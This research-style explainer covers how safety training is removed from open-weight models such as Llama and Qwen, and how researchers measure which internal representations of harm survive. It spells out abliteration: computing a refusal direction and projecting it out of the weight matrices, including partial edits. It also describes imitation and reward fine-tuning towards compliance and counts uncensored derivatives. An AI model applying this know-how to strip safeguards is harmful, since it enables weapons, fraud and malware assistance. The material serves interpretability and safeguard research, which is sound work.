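# How much internal structure survives when safety training is stripped from open-weight models

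## What is removed when an open model is made to stop refusing?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The best-known families are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Before release, developers usually train such a model to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or malware. Other people can then undo that training, and thousands of altered versions now circulate under labels such as "uncensored". A derivative is a model that someone makes by editing or further training a published, safety-trained model, which is called the original.

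A model altered to stop refusing answers most of the requests the original refused, but this does not show how much the two differ internally. The extent of that difference affects whether a developer can build safeguards that hold against someone who can change the weights, and whether findings about the original's internals still apply to the altered model.

### Weights, layers and activations

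A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers used in that computation. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the computation produces, and they change with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output.

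Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers before the model picks its next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

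A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space can have a meaning that no single number has. Early research tried to interpret neurons one at a time. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this worked badly because single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature. Much of the later work looks for directions instead. How far a point lies along one direction might indicate that the text is in French, while its position along another might indicate that the user is asking for something dangerous.

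### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, including chemistry and programming that could be used to commit crimes, but it has not been trained to answer questions or refuse them.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect example conversations, including refusals, and adjust the weights so that the model imitates them. They then usually train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a newer technique, omits the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the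 comparisons. When the comparisons favour a refusal over bomb-making instructions, training makes refusing more likely.

Safety training does not aim to delete what the base model knew. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) describes safety mechanisms as superimposed on models that already have broad abilities, and attributes the mechanisms' fragility to this. To refuse well, a model has to detect that a request is harmful (harm recognition) and then turn that recognition into a refusal. A modified model that no longer refuses might have lost harm recognition or only the link from recognition to refusal, and its answers alone do not show which.

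### Routes to a model that does not refuse

Abliteration edits a model's weights without any training. It first computes the refusal direction, which is the difference between the original model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to unit length. It then projects this direction out of matrices that write to the residual stream, so that their outputs have no component along it but are otherwise unchanged.

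A second route is to train the model further to imitate compliant answers to harmful requests. This is the same method that taught the model to refuse, but with the opposite examples. It does not target refusal specifically. Training changes the weights in whatever way makes the example answers more likely, including their style, length and mistakes.

Training by reward needs requests but no example answers. The model writes several answers to each request, a judge (often another language model) scores them for compliance, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Because the model learns from its own text, its writing style is less likely to drift towards someone else's. Kabir and Tiganj used abliteration, imitation and reward to make derivatives of the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the derivatives scored near the top of a five-point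 scale of harmful compliance.

Developers can also train a base model into an assistant on conversations with the refusals filtered out. The result can behave just like an uncensored derivative of a safety-trained model, but nothing has been removed, because the model never learned to refuse. This matters when comparing internals. A derivative can be compared with the safety-trained model it was made from, but a model trained this way has no safety-trained original. The base model's developer may have released its own assistant trained from the same base, but the differences between the two assistants include everything the developer's post-training did, and refusal is only one part of that.

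Public labels often leave this unclear. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) lists "refusal-filtered" fine-tuning among the techniques that retrain a model to comply, and that name would fit either starting point. Producers also combine routes, with some fine-tuning a model after abliterating it and others merging models, which means blending the weights of two or more into one. For 21 per cent of the original uncensored models that 10a Labs found, the public description doesn't indicate the technique.

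### How many there are

Most of these models are on Hugging Face, the largest public host of machine-learning models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) catalogued 1.86 million models there and traced their family trees. Many of the derived models received no new training. One IBM model had eighteen direct descendants, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantisations, copies that store the same weights at lower numerical precision so that they fit on smaller machines.

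Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest that safeguards were removed. Up to September 2025, the search found 8,608 repositories with 43.1 million recorded downloads. These repositories make up under half a per cent of the models on the site. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home graphics card.

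Sokhansanj also tested behaviour in a far smaller group, giving 50 unsafe requests to each of 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. (10a Labs quote 74.1 per cent, which comes from the preprint of the same study.) The selection of the 20 favoured large and recent models and took one from each family rather than sampling at random, so 80 per cent is only a rough indication for the other 8,588. The 5 unmodified models were not matched originals for the 20.

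Even so, the results suggest that modification reduces a model's tendency to refuse, and does so unevenly, rather than switching it from always refusing to always complying. The unmodified models already complied with about a fifth of the requests, and one, a distilled DeepSeek model, complied with 39 per cent. The modified models still failed to comply with a fifth. They complied noticeably less often with requests for biased or stereotyping content than with other harmful requests, perhaps because the people who build the training sets care less about unlocking that content.

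The later and larger survey by 10a Labs covers January 2024 to March 2026 and separates altered models from copies of them. It found 3,471 original uncensored models (first uploads of altered models) and 8,164 compressed redistributions, about 2.4 per original. Another 547 merges and 178 training datasets bring the total to 12,360 repositories. The 3,471 originals are the relevant count for a study of internals, since a compressed copy only passes on an existing change. Even that count may be too high, because the survey counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and a language model sorted them without a human check.

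Production of uncensored models has sped up. About 89 new ones appeared per month over the first 22 months of that period. After the release of a tool that automates abliteration in November 2025, the rate rose to about 338 per month, and in early 2026 that tool accounted for 54 per cent of new production. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they outnumbered models altered by other methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the most recent count, of more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. This is lower than the total from 10a Labs but does not indicate a decline, because a tag count misses models without those tags, whereas 10a Labs searched for dozens of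 terms and reviewed the full output of the most prolific accounts.

Abliteration is now the most common way to stop an open model from refusing, and much of the research on internals is about it. Results for abliterated models may not apply to the many derivatives that were made by training.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

People often call these edits shallow, and call safety training shallow because the edits work. "Shallow" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

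Saying that a model's structure survives can mean that its weights changed little. The usual measure is the weight difference, which is the modified model's weights minus the original's. The size of the change depends on whether we count entries or directions. Abliteration typically changes almost every entry in a matrix it edits, but only along one direction out of several thousand.

Internal structure surviving can mean that the activations changed little, so that the two models' residual streams stay close together when both read the same text. A small weight difference does not guarantee this, because later layers can amplify a change in an early one. A large weight difference can also leave the activations passed between layers unchanged. For example, if the hidden units inside a layer are shuffled along with all their connections, most of the layer's weights will differ from the original's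 entry by entry, but its output will be exactly the same.

"Shallow" can also mean that other abilities survived. On Kabir and Tiganj's standard test of school arithmetic problems, the original Llama model scored 76.9 per cent, its abliterated derivative 77.0 and the derivative trained by imitation 2.4. All three can write fluent text and both derivatives comply with harmful requests, but the one trained by imitation can barely do arithmetic. *Ablating Safety* (2026) allows that when refusal and ability fall together like this, the two may be entangled inside the model. But clumsy training would produce the same pattern, and Kabir and Tiganj grant that their training settings may explain part of the damage.

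Finally, "shallow" can mean that a small repair brings refusal back. This is separate from how easily refusal was removed. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under 200 dollars, which is evidence about the original's safety training, not about how readily refusal returns. Kabir and Tiganj tried one such repair, restoring the original's refusal direction inside each derivative. Refusal came back strongly in the abliterated models, partly in those trained by reward, and hardly at all in those trained by imitation. The reward-trained models were therefore not the easiest to repair, even though their activations had stayed closest to the originals' and they were the shallowest by that measure. The experiment covers only two models of modest size, without repeated training runs, and the repair needs the original's refusal direction,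 so it is more a diagnosis than a usable fix.

The separation is easier to see in a hypothetical model with 20 layers, 240 million weights and a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. The seventh number rises when a request is harmful, and only layer 2 writes to it, using 4,000 weights. When someone sets those weights to zero, the model stops refusing.

Only one weight in 60,000 has changed, so the edit is very shallow when measured by weights. On harmless requests the seventh number was already close to zero, so the activations hardly change. On harmful requests all 18 of the later layers no longer receive the signal, and their activations may change a great deal. The model does as well as before on tests of arithmetic and general knowledge, but much worse at sorting messages into dangerous and safe ones if it relied on the same number for that job. Anyone who has the original model can reverse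 the edit in a moment by copying back 4,000 numbers. Someone who has only the edited model does not know what those numbers were, and would have to train it to refuse again.

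## How can one tell whether internal structure has survived?

In the hypothetical 20-layer model it was easy to see what the edit removed, because a single number carried the signal and only one layer wrote it. Real models are not so tidy. Researchers have to run the same prompts through the original and the derivative, record the activations and compare them. Four measures do most of this work: the cosine between two directions, separation, the accuracy of linear probes, and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Each can come out unchanged when something important has changed, and most can also do the reverse. (Other methods compare the spectra of the weights, or the features that sparse autoencoders and crosscoders learn.)

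### Cosine between two directions

Suppose that a is the direction from harmless to harmful requests in the original, and b is the same direction computed afresh in the derivative. The cosine between them is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In spaces this large, chance gives values very close to 0. By a formula in Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.012 on average, ignoring sign. So a cosine of 0.3 is a substantial resemblance, even though it would look weak as an ordinary correlation.

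The cosine does not depend on length, so it is still 1 if the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks to a tenth of its former size but keeps its direction.

A low cosine is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues consider a network whose output is w · h, where h is the internal representation and w is the weights applied to it. Rotating h and w together changes the internal directions but leaves the output the same for every input. A derivative starts from the original's weights, so a rotation of the whole representation seems less likely than it would be between two models trained separately. But further training could still change a direction and the layers that use it together.

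If abliteration is complete, the derivative's residual stream has no component along the deleted direction, so any direction that researchers refit there must have a cosine of 0 with the deleted one. That result confirms that the edit worked, but harmful and harmless requests may still differ along other directions.

Two directions fitted to different prompts in the same model will differ somewhat, so the baseline cosine is below 1. A derivative model's cosine with the original means little until one has measured that baseline.

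### Separation

Separation measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along a direction, relative to the spread within each group. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, uses it to screen models for altered safety training. For each prompt, take the dot product of its activation with the unit-length direction. Then

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

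where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation for harmful requests, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those for harmless ones. If both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a separation of 4 means that a cut-off halfway between the means puts about one prompt in 44 on the wrong side.

Separation is measured only along the line joining the two means, and another line may distinguish the two groups better. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ on average by 2 units on each of two axes, but the first axis has a standard deviation of 10 from unrelated causes and the second only 0.5. The line joining the means runs diagonally and includes most of the first axis's noise, so the separation along it is 0.4. Along the second axis alone, it is 4. A low separation therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the distinction.

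A high separation doesn't show that the model acts on it. Messenger tested DarkIdol, a fine-tuned derivative of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its separation was 5.45, against 5.67 for the original, and its direction had hardly moved, yet it had a compliance rate of 97 per cent on 20 harmful prompts.

A fitted direction can also appear to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones purely by chance. Messenger fits each direction to 16 pairs of prompts, matched in wording so that they differ mainly in harmfulness. Even in a model that did not distinguish the two groups, their averages would differ slightly in every dimension. The fitted direction runs from one average to the other, so it adds up these differences. If the noise is independent and equally large in p dimensions, and each group has n prompts, the spurious separation is about √(2p/n), which is 22.6 for 4,096 dimensions and 16 prompts per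 group.

Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, and matched wording cancels some of the noise, so the true inflation is much smaller. But with 50 effective dimensions the formula still gives 2.5, which is above Messenger's cut-off of 2.0 for "no safety training detected". Choosing the layer with the largest separation, as Messenger also does, raises the figure further. Held-out prompts are essential because the spurious separation averages zero on prompts that were not used to fit the direction or choose the layer.

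Messenger estimates the uncertainty by resampling the 16 pairs a thousand times. The resulting 95 per cent intervals have a median width of 3.36, about as large as many of the differences of interest. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the original estimate of 8.37 lies above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to fitting the direction to the sample and recommends quoting the lower end of the interval instead. That is sensible, but upward bias can't be the only problem, because the estimates for two base models fall below their intervals (0.69 against 0.76 to 2.70 for Llama-3.1-8B). Resampling gives some idea of the noise, but it can't replace held-out prompts because it reuses the pairs that fixed the direction.

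### Old probes and fresh probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations. It usually has the form

probability of "harmful" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the offset b. Unlike the line between two means, w can tilt away from noisy axes, so a probe may find a distinction that separation understates.

To compare the models, one can measure the accuracy of two probes on the derivative, one trained on the original model and applied unchanged, and the other trained on the derivative itself. If both do well on held-out prompts, the information is still there and in roughly the same place. If only the second does well, the information has moved. If both fail, the information is gone, or at least no linear classifier can find it with the prompts available.

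The old probe can fail only because its cut-off is in the wrong place. If an edit shifts every activation by the same amount, w may still rank all the prompts correctly, but the offset b no longer fits. One can detect this by measuring how well the probe ranks prompts as well as how often it classifies them correctly.

The fresh probe's accuracy on its training prompts is not evidence that structure has survived, because with 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any labelling perfectly, even a random one. Accuracy on held-out prompts is better evidence, especially when compared with the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Even then, the probe may have learned only which topics tend to be dangerous, since harmful requests mention explosives more often than harmless ones do. Including harmless questions about explosives in the test set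 would help rule this out.

### CKA

The first three measures need a specific property to look for. CKA compares whole sets of activations. For each model, compute the dot product between the activations of every pair of prompts, after subtracting the average activation. This gives a table of which prompts the model treats as alike. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write it as

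CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y hold the two models' centred activations, with one row per prompt, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience, as similar to CKA but with distances between pairs of examples instead of dot products.

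CKA stays the same if someone rotates either set of activations or multiplies it by a constant, so it avoids the problem cosine similarity has with rotated representations. It became popular because it was much better than rival methods at matching layers between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting points, then paired each layer of one copy with the most similar layer of another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and 15.1 per cent for the best of several methods based on canonical correlation.

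CKA has also had some success with fine-tuned language models. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT, GPT-2 and T5 before and after fine-tuning and found that the later layers changed most. Where CKA between the two versions was lower, classifiers trained on their activations tended to differ more in accuracy. So CKA can detect the broad effects of training, but it may miss the loss of a single behaviour, and a short derivation shows why.

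### Why CKA can miss a lost behaviour

The principal axes of the original model's activations are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Suppose an edit deletes one axis, with variance v, and leaves everything else unchanged.

In these coordinates XᵀX is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the variances (times a constant that cancels). YᵀX and YᵀY are the same matrix with v replaced by zero. Write S for the sum of all the squared variances, including v². Then the top of the CKA fraction is S − v², and the bottom is √S × √(S − v²), so

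CKA = √(1 − v²/S)

CKA weights each axis by the square of its variance, so deleting a small axis barely changes the score. If one axis has variance 10 and a hundred others have variance 1 each, the sum of squared variances, S, is 100 + 100 = 200, and deleting one of the hundred gives a CKA of √(1 − 1/200) = 0.9975. Most readers would take that score to mean "unchanged", but if the deleted axis were the only one that led to refusal, the model would have stopped refusing altogether.

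Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive a closely related result for replacing one axis's values with noise of equal variance. Their formula has no square root and gives 0.995 in the same example. They also show that the problem is worse for CKA than for some alternatives. Their formulas would give about 0.91 in this example for angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and scores the remaining mismatch.

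Tests on real networks give similar results. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal axes one at a time, starting from the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA did not detect a change until 97 per cent of the axes had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80 per cent to 63 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Procrustes distance was better but still not very sensitive, reaching its threshold when about 85 per cent of the axes had been deleted and the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent.

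*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing the top component alone cut CKA to 0.273 in an artificial dataset with steeply falling variances. Variance is nearly as concentrated in some language models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of certain models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas models such as Llama-3-8B need hundreds. When variance is this concentrated, CKA mostly measures whether those one or two components have survived, so the same score may mean different things in different model families. One remedy, used in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), is to drop the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA.

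### The choice of prompts

The variance along an axis depends on the prompts as well as the model, which matters a great deal for refusal. If a share q of the prompts is harmful, and the harmful and harmless means lie a distance d apart along an axis, the gap adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance along it.

Change the example so that one of the hundred small axes carries harmfulness, with a variance of 1 within each group and a gap of 6 between the means. That is a separation of 6, within the range of Messenger's estimates for safety-trained models. Deleting the axis then gives these values:

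| Share of harmful prompts | Variance along the axis | CKA after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| 2% | 1.7 | 0.993 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 0.816 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 0.958 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.998 |

The edit is identical in every row. CKA barely detects it on a general sample of text, where harmful requests are rare. Sensitivity rises as harmful requests are added, until they make up half the sample, and then falls. With harmful prompts alone, CKA cannot detect a change in the gap between harmful and harmless requests, because subtracting the average activation removes whatever all the prompts have in common. Kabir and Tiganj computed CKA on harmful prompts only, so their scores would not show such a change.

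Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts can still be informative. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, code and other reasoning with no harmful content, and both then complied with harmful requests more often. The researchers divided the CKA distance (1 minus CKA) on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones. The ratio reached 2.27 in one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model. In the last layers of the 7-billion-parameter model it was between 0.70 and 0.91, so activations there had changed more on harmless prompts.

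Ordinary CKA also drifts towards 1 when there are many more dimensions than prompts, even if the two sets of activations are unrelated. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation which, for two models of equal width p and n prompts, reduces to p / (p + n + 1). For 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, pure noise would score about 0.98. Neerudu and colleagues describe their computation for 100 sentences in 768 dimensions, where noise would score 0.88. Activations are far from pure noise, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but a score of 0.95 from a hundred prompts is weak evidence of similarity on its own.

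A debiased version of CKA stays near zero for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues also recommend a shuffled control, which means deliberately mismatching the examples between the two systems. When they did this with image classifiers and recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for the other, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on the images.

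A low CKA can mislead as well. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers altered a network's representations to produce almost any CKA score they chose while barely changing the network's behaviour. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models trained to have a low CKA with one another still made very similar predictions. These cases are somewhat artificial, since nobody making an uncensored model is trying to manipulate CKA, but they show that the score has no fixed relation to behaviour.

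### Information a model contains and information it uses

All four measures describe activations. None of them shows which parts of the activations affect the output.

A probe could decode harmfulness perfectly from a residual-stream activation h even if later layers did not use that information. Suppose that harmfulness lies along a unit-length direction r, and that later layers apply weights w to h, so their response is w · h. Moving h by α along r changes the response by α(w · r). If w is perpendicular to r, this change is zero for any α.

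Zhu and colleagues trained one set of probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and another to predict whether the model would refuse. After fine-tuning, the harm probes still reached an accuracy of 0.98 in both models, but the refusal probes did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. The harm result is fairly convincing evidence that the information is still present. The refusal result is less convincing, because a probe can also fall to that level when one outcome is rare and it has few examples to learn from. Neither result shows what the models do with the information, which would require changing the activations and seeing how the answers change.

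There are three common ways to do so, with r again a direction of unit length:

- Ablation removes the component along r while the model runs: h′ = h − (h · r)r. If the original stops refusing, its refusals depended on that component.
- Addition pushes the activation along r: h′ = h + αr. If a derivative starts refusing again, its later layers can still turn this signal into a refusal.
- Patching copies the component from one model to the other. If o and d are the original's and the derivative's activations on the same prompt, the patched activation is d + ((o − d) · r)r. This gives the derivative the value that the original would have had, so there is no strength α to choose.

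These tests need controls, because almost any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes. The basic control is a random direction, which must move the activation as far as the real intervention does. Matching the length of r is not enough. Ablating a random direction in 4,096 dimensions removes on average only 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length, so it will nearly always look harmless compared with ablating a direction along which activations are large. Even a random direction matched for distance is a lenient control, since the later layers are probably insensitive to most of the change it makes. A direction for an unrelated property, such as whether the text is in French, is a stricter control.

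The tests need to include harmless prompts, because if adding r makes a derivative refuse even a request for a cake recipe, it has caused indiscriminate refusal rather than restored the original model's judgment. The scoring also needs to check that the answers are readable, because a model that writes gibberish stops complying with harmful requests without refusing them.

Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones. If ablating r does nothing, the model may still carry a copy of the signal along another direction. Kabir and Tiganj's repair mostly failed in the models trained by imitation. This could be because those models lost the machinery that turns the signal into a refusal, or because the machinery remains but responds to a different direction than in the original model. Kabir and Tiganj caution that neither their similarity scores nor their patching can establish that safety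 representations are preserved or destroyed. To separate the two explanations, one would have to look for a direction in the derivative's own activations that restores refusal, and test it against the same controls.

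## What does abliteration take out of a model?

Abliteration makes a model stop refusing by deleting one direction from what the model writes to its residual stream. It is the only such method whose immediate effect can be written in one line of algebra. Its further effects are harder to work out, because information about harm may also lie along other directions and every later layer computes with the altered stream.

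### The projection

The refusal direction is r = v / ‖v‖, where v, the difference of means, is the original's mean activation on harmful prompts minus its mean on harmless ones, at one layer and one token position. The edit replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

W is a matrix that part of the model uses to write to the residual stream. For an input x, it writes Wx. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The direction r is a column vector, and rᵀ is the same vector written as a row. Their product r rᵀ is a square matrix that turns any vector y into r(r · y), the part of y that lies along r. The edited matrix therefore writes Wx − r(r · Wx), which is the old output minus its component along r.

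In two dimensions, let r be (0.6, 0.8) and let a layer write (5, 0). The component along r is 3, so the edit subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and the layer now writes (3.2, −2.4). Both coordinates change, but the edit removes only the component along r.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extracting one such direction, r, for each of 13 open chat models. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers ablated r at every layer and token. Adding r to the activations on harmless instructions made the models refuse those. Projecting r out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect as ablating it while the model runs, because nothing along r can then enter the stream.

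Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. The addition test supports the claim that it is sufficient, but doesn't rule out that other directions are too. Their evidence that it is necessary comes only from harmful requests.

### A signal spread over three axes

A small example shows how much of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests can survive the edit. Its residual stream has three axes. At the layer where researchers measured r, the two kinds of request differ only on axis 1, so the edit deletes axis 1. By a later layer of the original model, other parts of the model have added to this difference, and the difference between the two means is (3, 1, 0). The standard deviation is 0.5 on every axis, and the axes are uncorrelated.

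Before the edit, the means at that later layer are √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 apart, a separation of 6.3. After it, only the gap of 1 on axis 2 remains, and the separation is 2.0. The cosine between the old and new differences of means is 1/3.16, or 0.32. If both groups follow bell curves, the accuracy of the best linear classifier falls from about 99.9 per cent to 84 per cent, which is still far better than guessing.

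Had r pointed along (3, 1, 0), the edit would have deleted the whole difference. The two means would coincide, and no linear classifier at that layer could do better than 50 per cent. For cases in between, let c be the cosine between the deleted direction and the later layer's own difference of means. With equal spread on every axis, a share √(1 − c²) of the separation survives:

| Cosine c | Separation after the edit | Best linear classifier |
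|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 0.50 | 5.5 | 99.7% |

Even when the removed direction has a cosine of 0.95 with a layer's difference of means, a classifier is still right five times in six. The amount that survives therefore depends on how much the direction of the difference of means changes from layer to layer. An edit that removes the same direction at every layer should leave more behind than one that fits a new direction at each layer.

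Many edits are also partial. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) writes the formula with a strength α in front of r rᵀ, so that α = 0.6 removes 60 per cent of the component. In the example, this would shrink the gap on axis 1 from 3 to 1.2 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2. The separation would still be 6 standard deviations, so a freshly trained probe would do exactly as well as before. The model's later layers can't retrain themselves to fit the smaller signal, which at 40 per cent of its usual size may be too weak to trigger a refusal. A partial edit can therefore change behaviour completely while leaving harmfulness as easy to read from the activations as before.

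### What the later layers do with the altered stream

The example depends on the later layers writing to axes 2 and 3 as before. They may not, because the edit changes the stream they read from.

Deleting axis 1 could also shrink the activation along axis 2, if some layer computes its contribution to axis 2 from the activation along axis 1. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) saw something like this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found a second direction that controls refusal, at right angles to the difference of means. When they ablated each direction in turn on 128 harmful instructions, the other weakened in later layers.

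Later layers can also make up for part of the loss. Some of this happens automatically, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If r accounts for a fifth of an activation's squared length, deleting r makes the rest of the activation about 12 per cent larger after rescaling.

Another kind of compensation needs a backup, a part of the model that becomes active only when the usual signal is missing. Suppose a later layer writes 2 units along axis 3 whenever a request is harmful but axis 1 is inactive. This never happens in the original model, which is why the means did not differ on axis 3. After the edit, the difference becomes (0, 1, 2), the separation recovers from 2.0 to 4.5, and a newly trained linear classifier is right almost 99 per cent of the time. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and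 colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features that fit this description, since they stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier features. A complete edit stops later layers from writing along r, but they can still use other directions. If the edit covers only some of the layers, the others can also write along r again.

A simple way to look for these effects is to project r out of the original's recorded activations at a late layer and compare the result with the derivative's actual activations on the same prompts. In the example, the projection predicts a difference of (0, 1, 0). A smaller difference on axis 2 would indicate further loss, and a new difference on axis 3 would indicate compensation. There is little direct evidence of compensation in abliterated models. These models mostly comply, so any compensation is usually too weak to restore refusal, but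 it could still strengthen the signal that a probe detects.

### One refusal direction or several?

Three studies argue that refusal depends on more than one direction, so abliterating a single direction may leave part of the mechanism in place. The studies mean different things by "more than one direction".

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts, and they aimed for every mixture they sampled to work. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the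 sampled directions worked poorly, though this effect was weaker in larger models.

Perpendicular directions can still affect one another in later layers, so the team then applied a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if ablating one did not change how strongly the other was expressed at any layer. They found several directions independent of the difference of means and of each other. Each had a clear effect on refusal, though those found later had weaker effects. An edit that deletes only the difference of means should leave these other directions mostly intact, even though the model complies after the edit.

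It's less clear that the original model uses all of these directions when it refuses normally, because optimisation only shows that manipulating them can control refusal. The team also generated the example answers for their search by ablating the ordinary refusal direction, and they acknowledge that optimising every direction towards the same answers may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms are.

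*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how safety training changes a model's activations. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an extra round of safety training on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal, and fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it. One dominant direction of change predicted refusal well, and removing it eliminated the new ability to refuse. Smaller perpendicular directions responded to features such as hypothetical framing or role-play. When the researchers removed one of these, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the rest. The smaller directions also influenced the dominant one, and suppressing most of them reduced refusal even with the dominant direction left in place. Since the training data consisted largely of jailbreaks, the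 smaller directions found probably reflect that data more than refusal in general.

To compare reasons for refusing, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from each of 11 sets of prompts. These included harmful requests, requests the model could not carry out, requests too vague to answer, and prompts that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have cosines near zero, so most of these directions are strongly related, but they are not the same.

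Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. In Gemma, refusals rose to between 92 and 100 per cent on prompts that called for refusal, and to between 93 and 100 per cent on harmless ones. The wording varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others a short expression of confusion. Part of the agreement is a ceiling effect, because refusal rates can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything. But Joad and colleagues report a broadly similar trade-off at weaker strengths.

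In 26 of 33 combinations of model and direction, ablating (deleting) a single direction turned fewer than a fifth of the model's refusals into answers. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 prompt sets turned 70 to 87 per cent into answers. Ablating the general safety direction reversed only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the original experiments or with the team's statement that safety-style refusals collapsed after such an edit. The mix of requests in the test may explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

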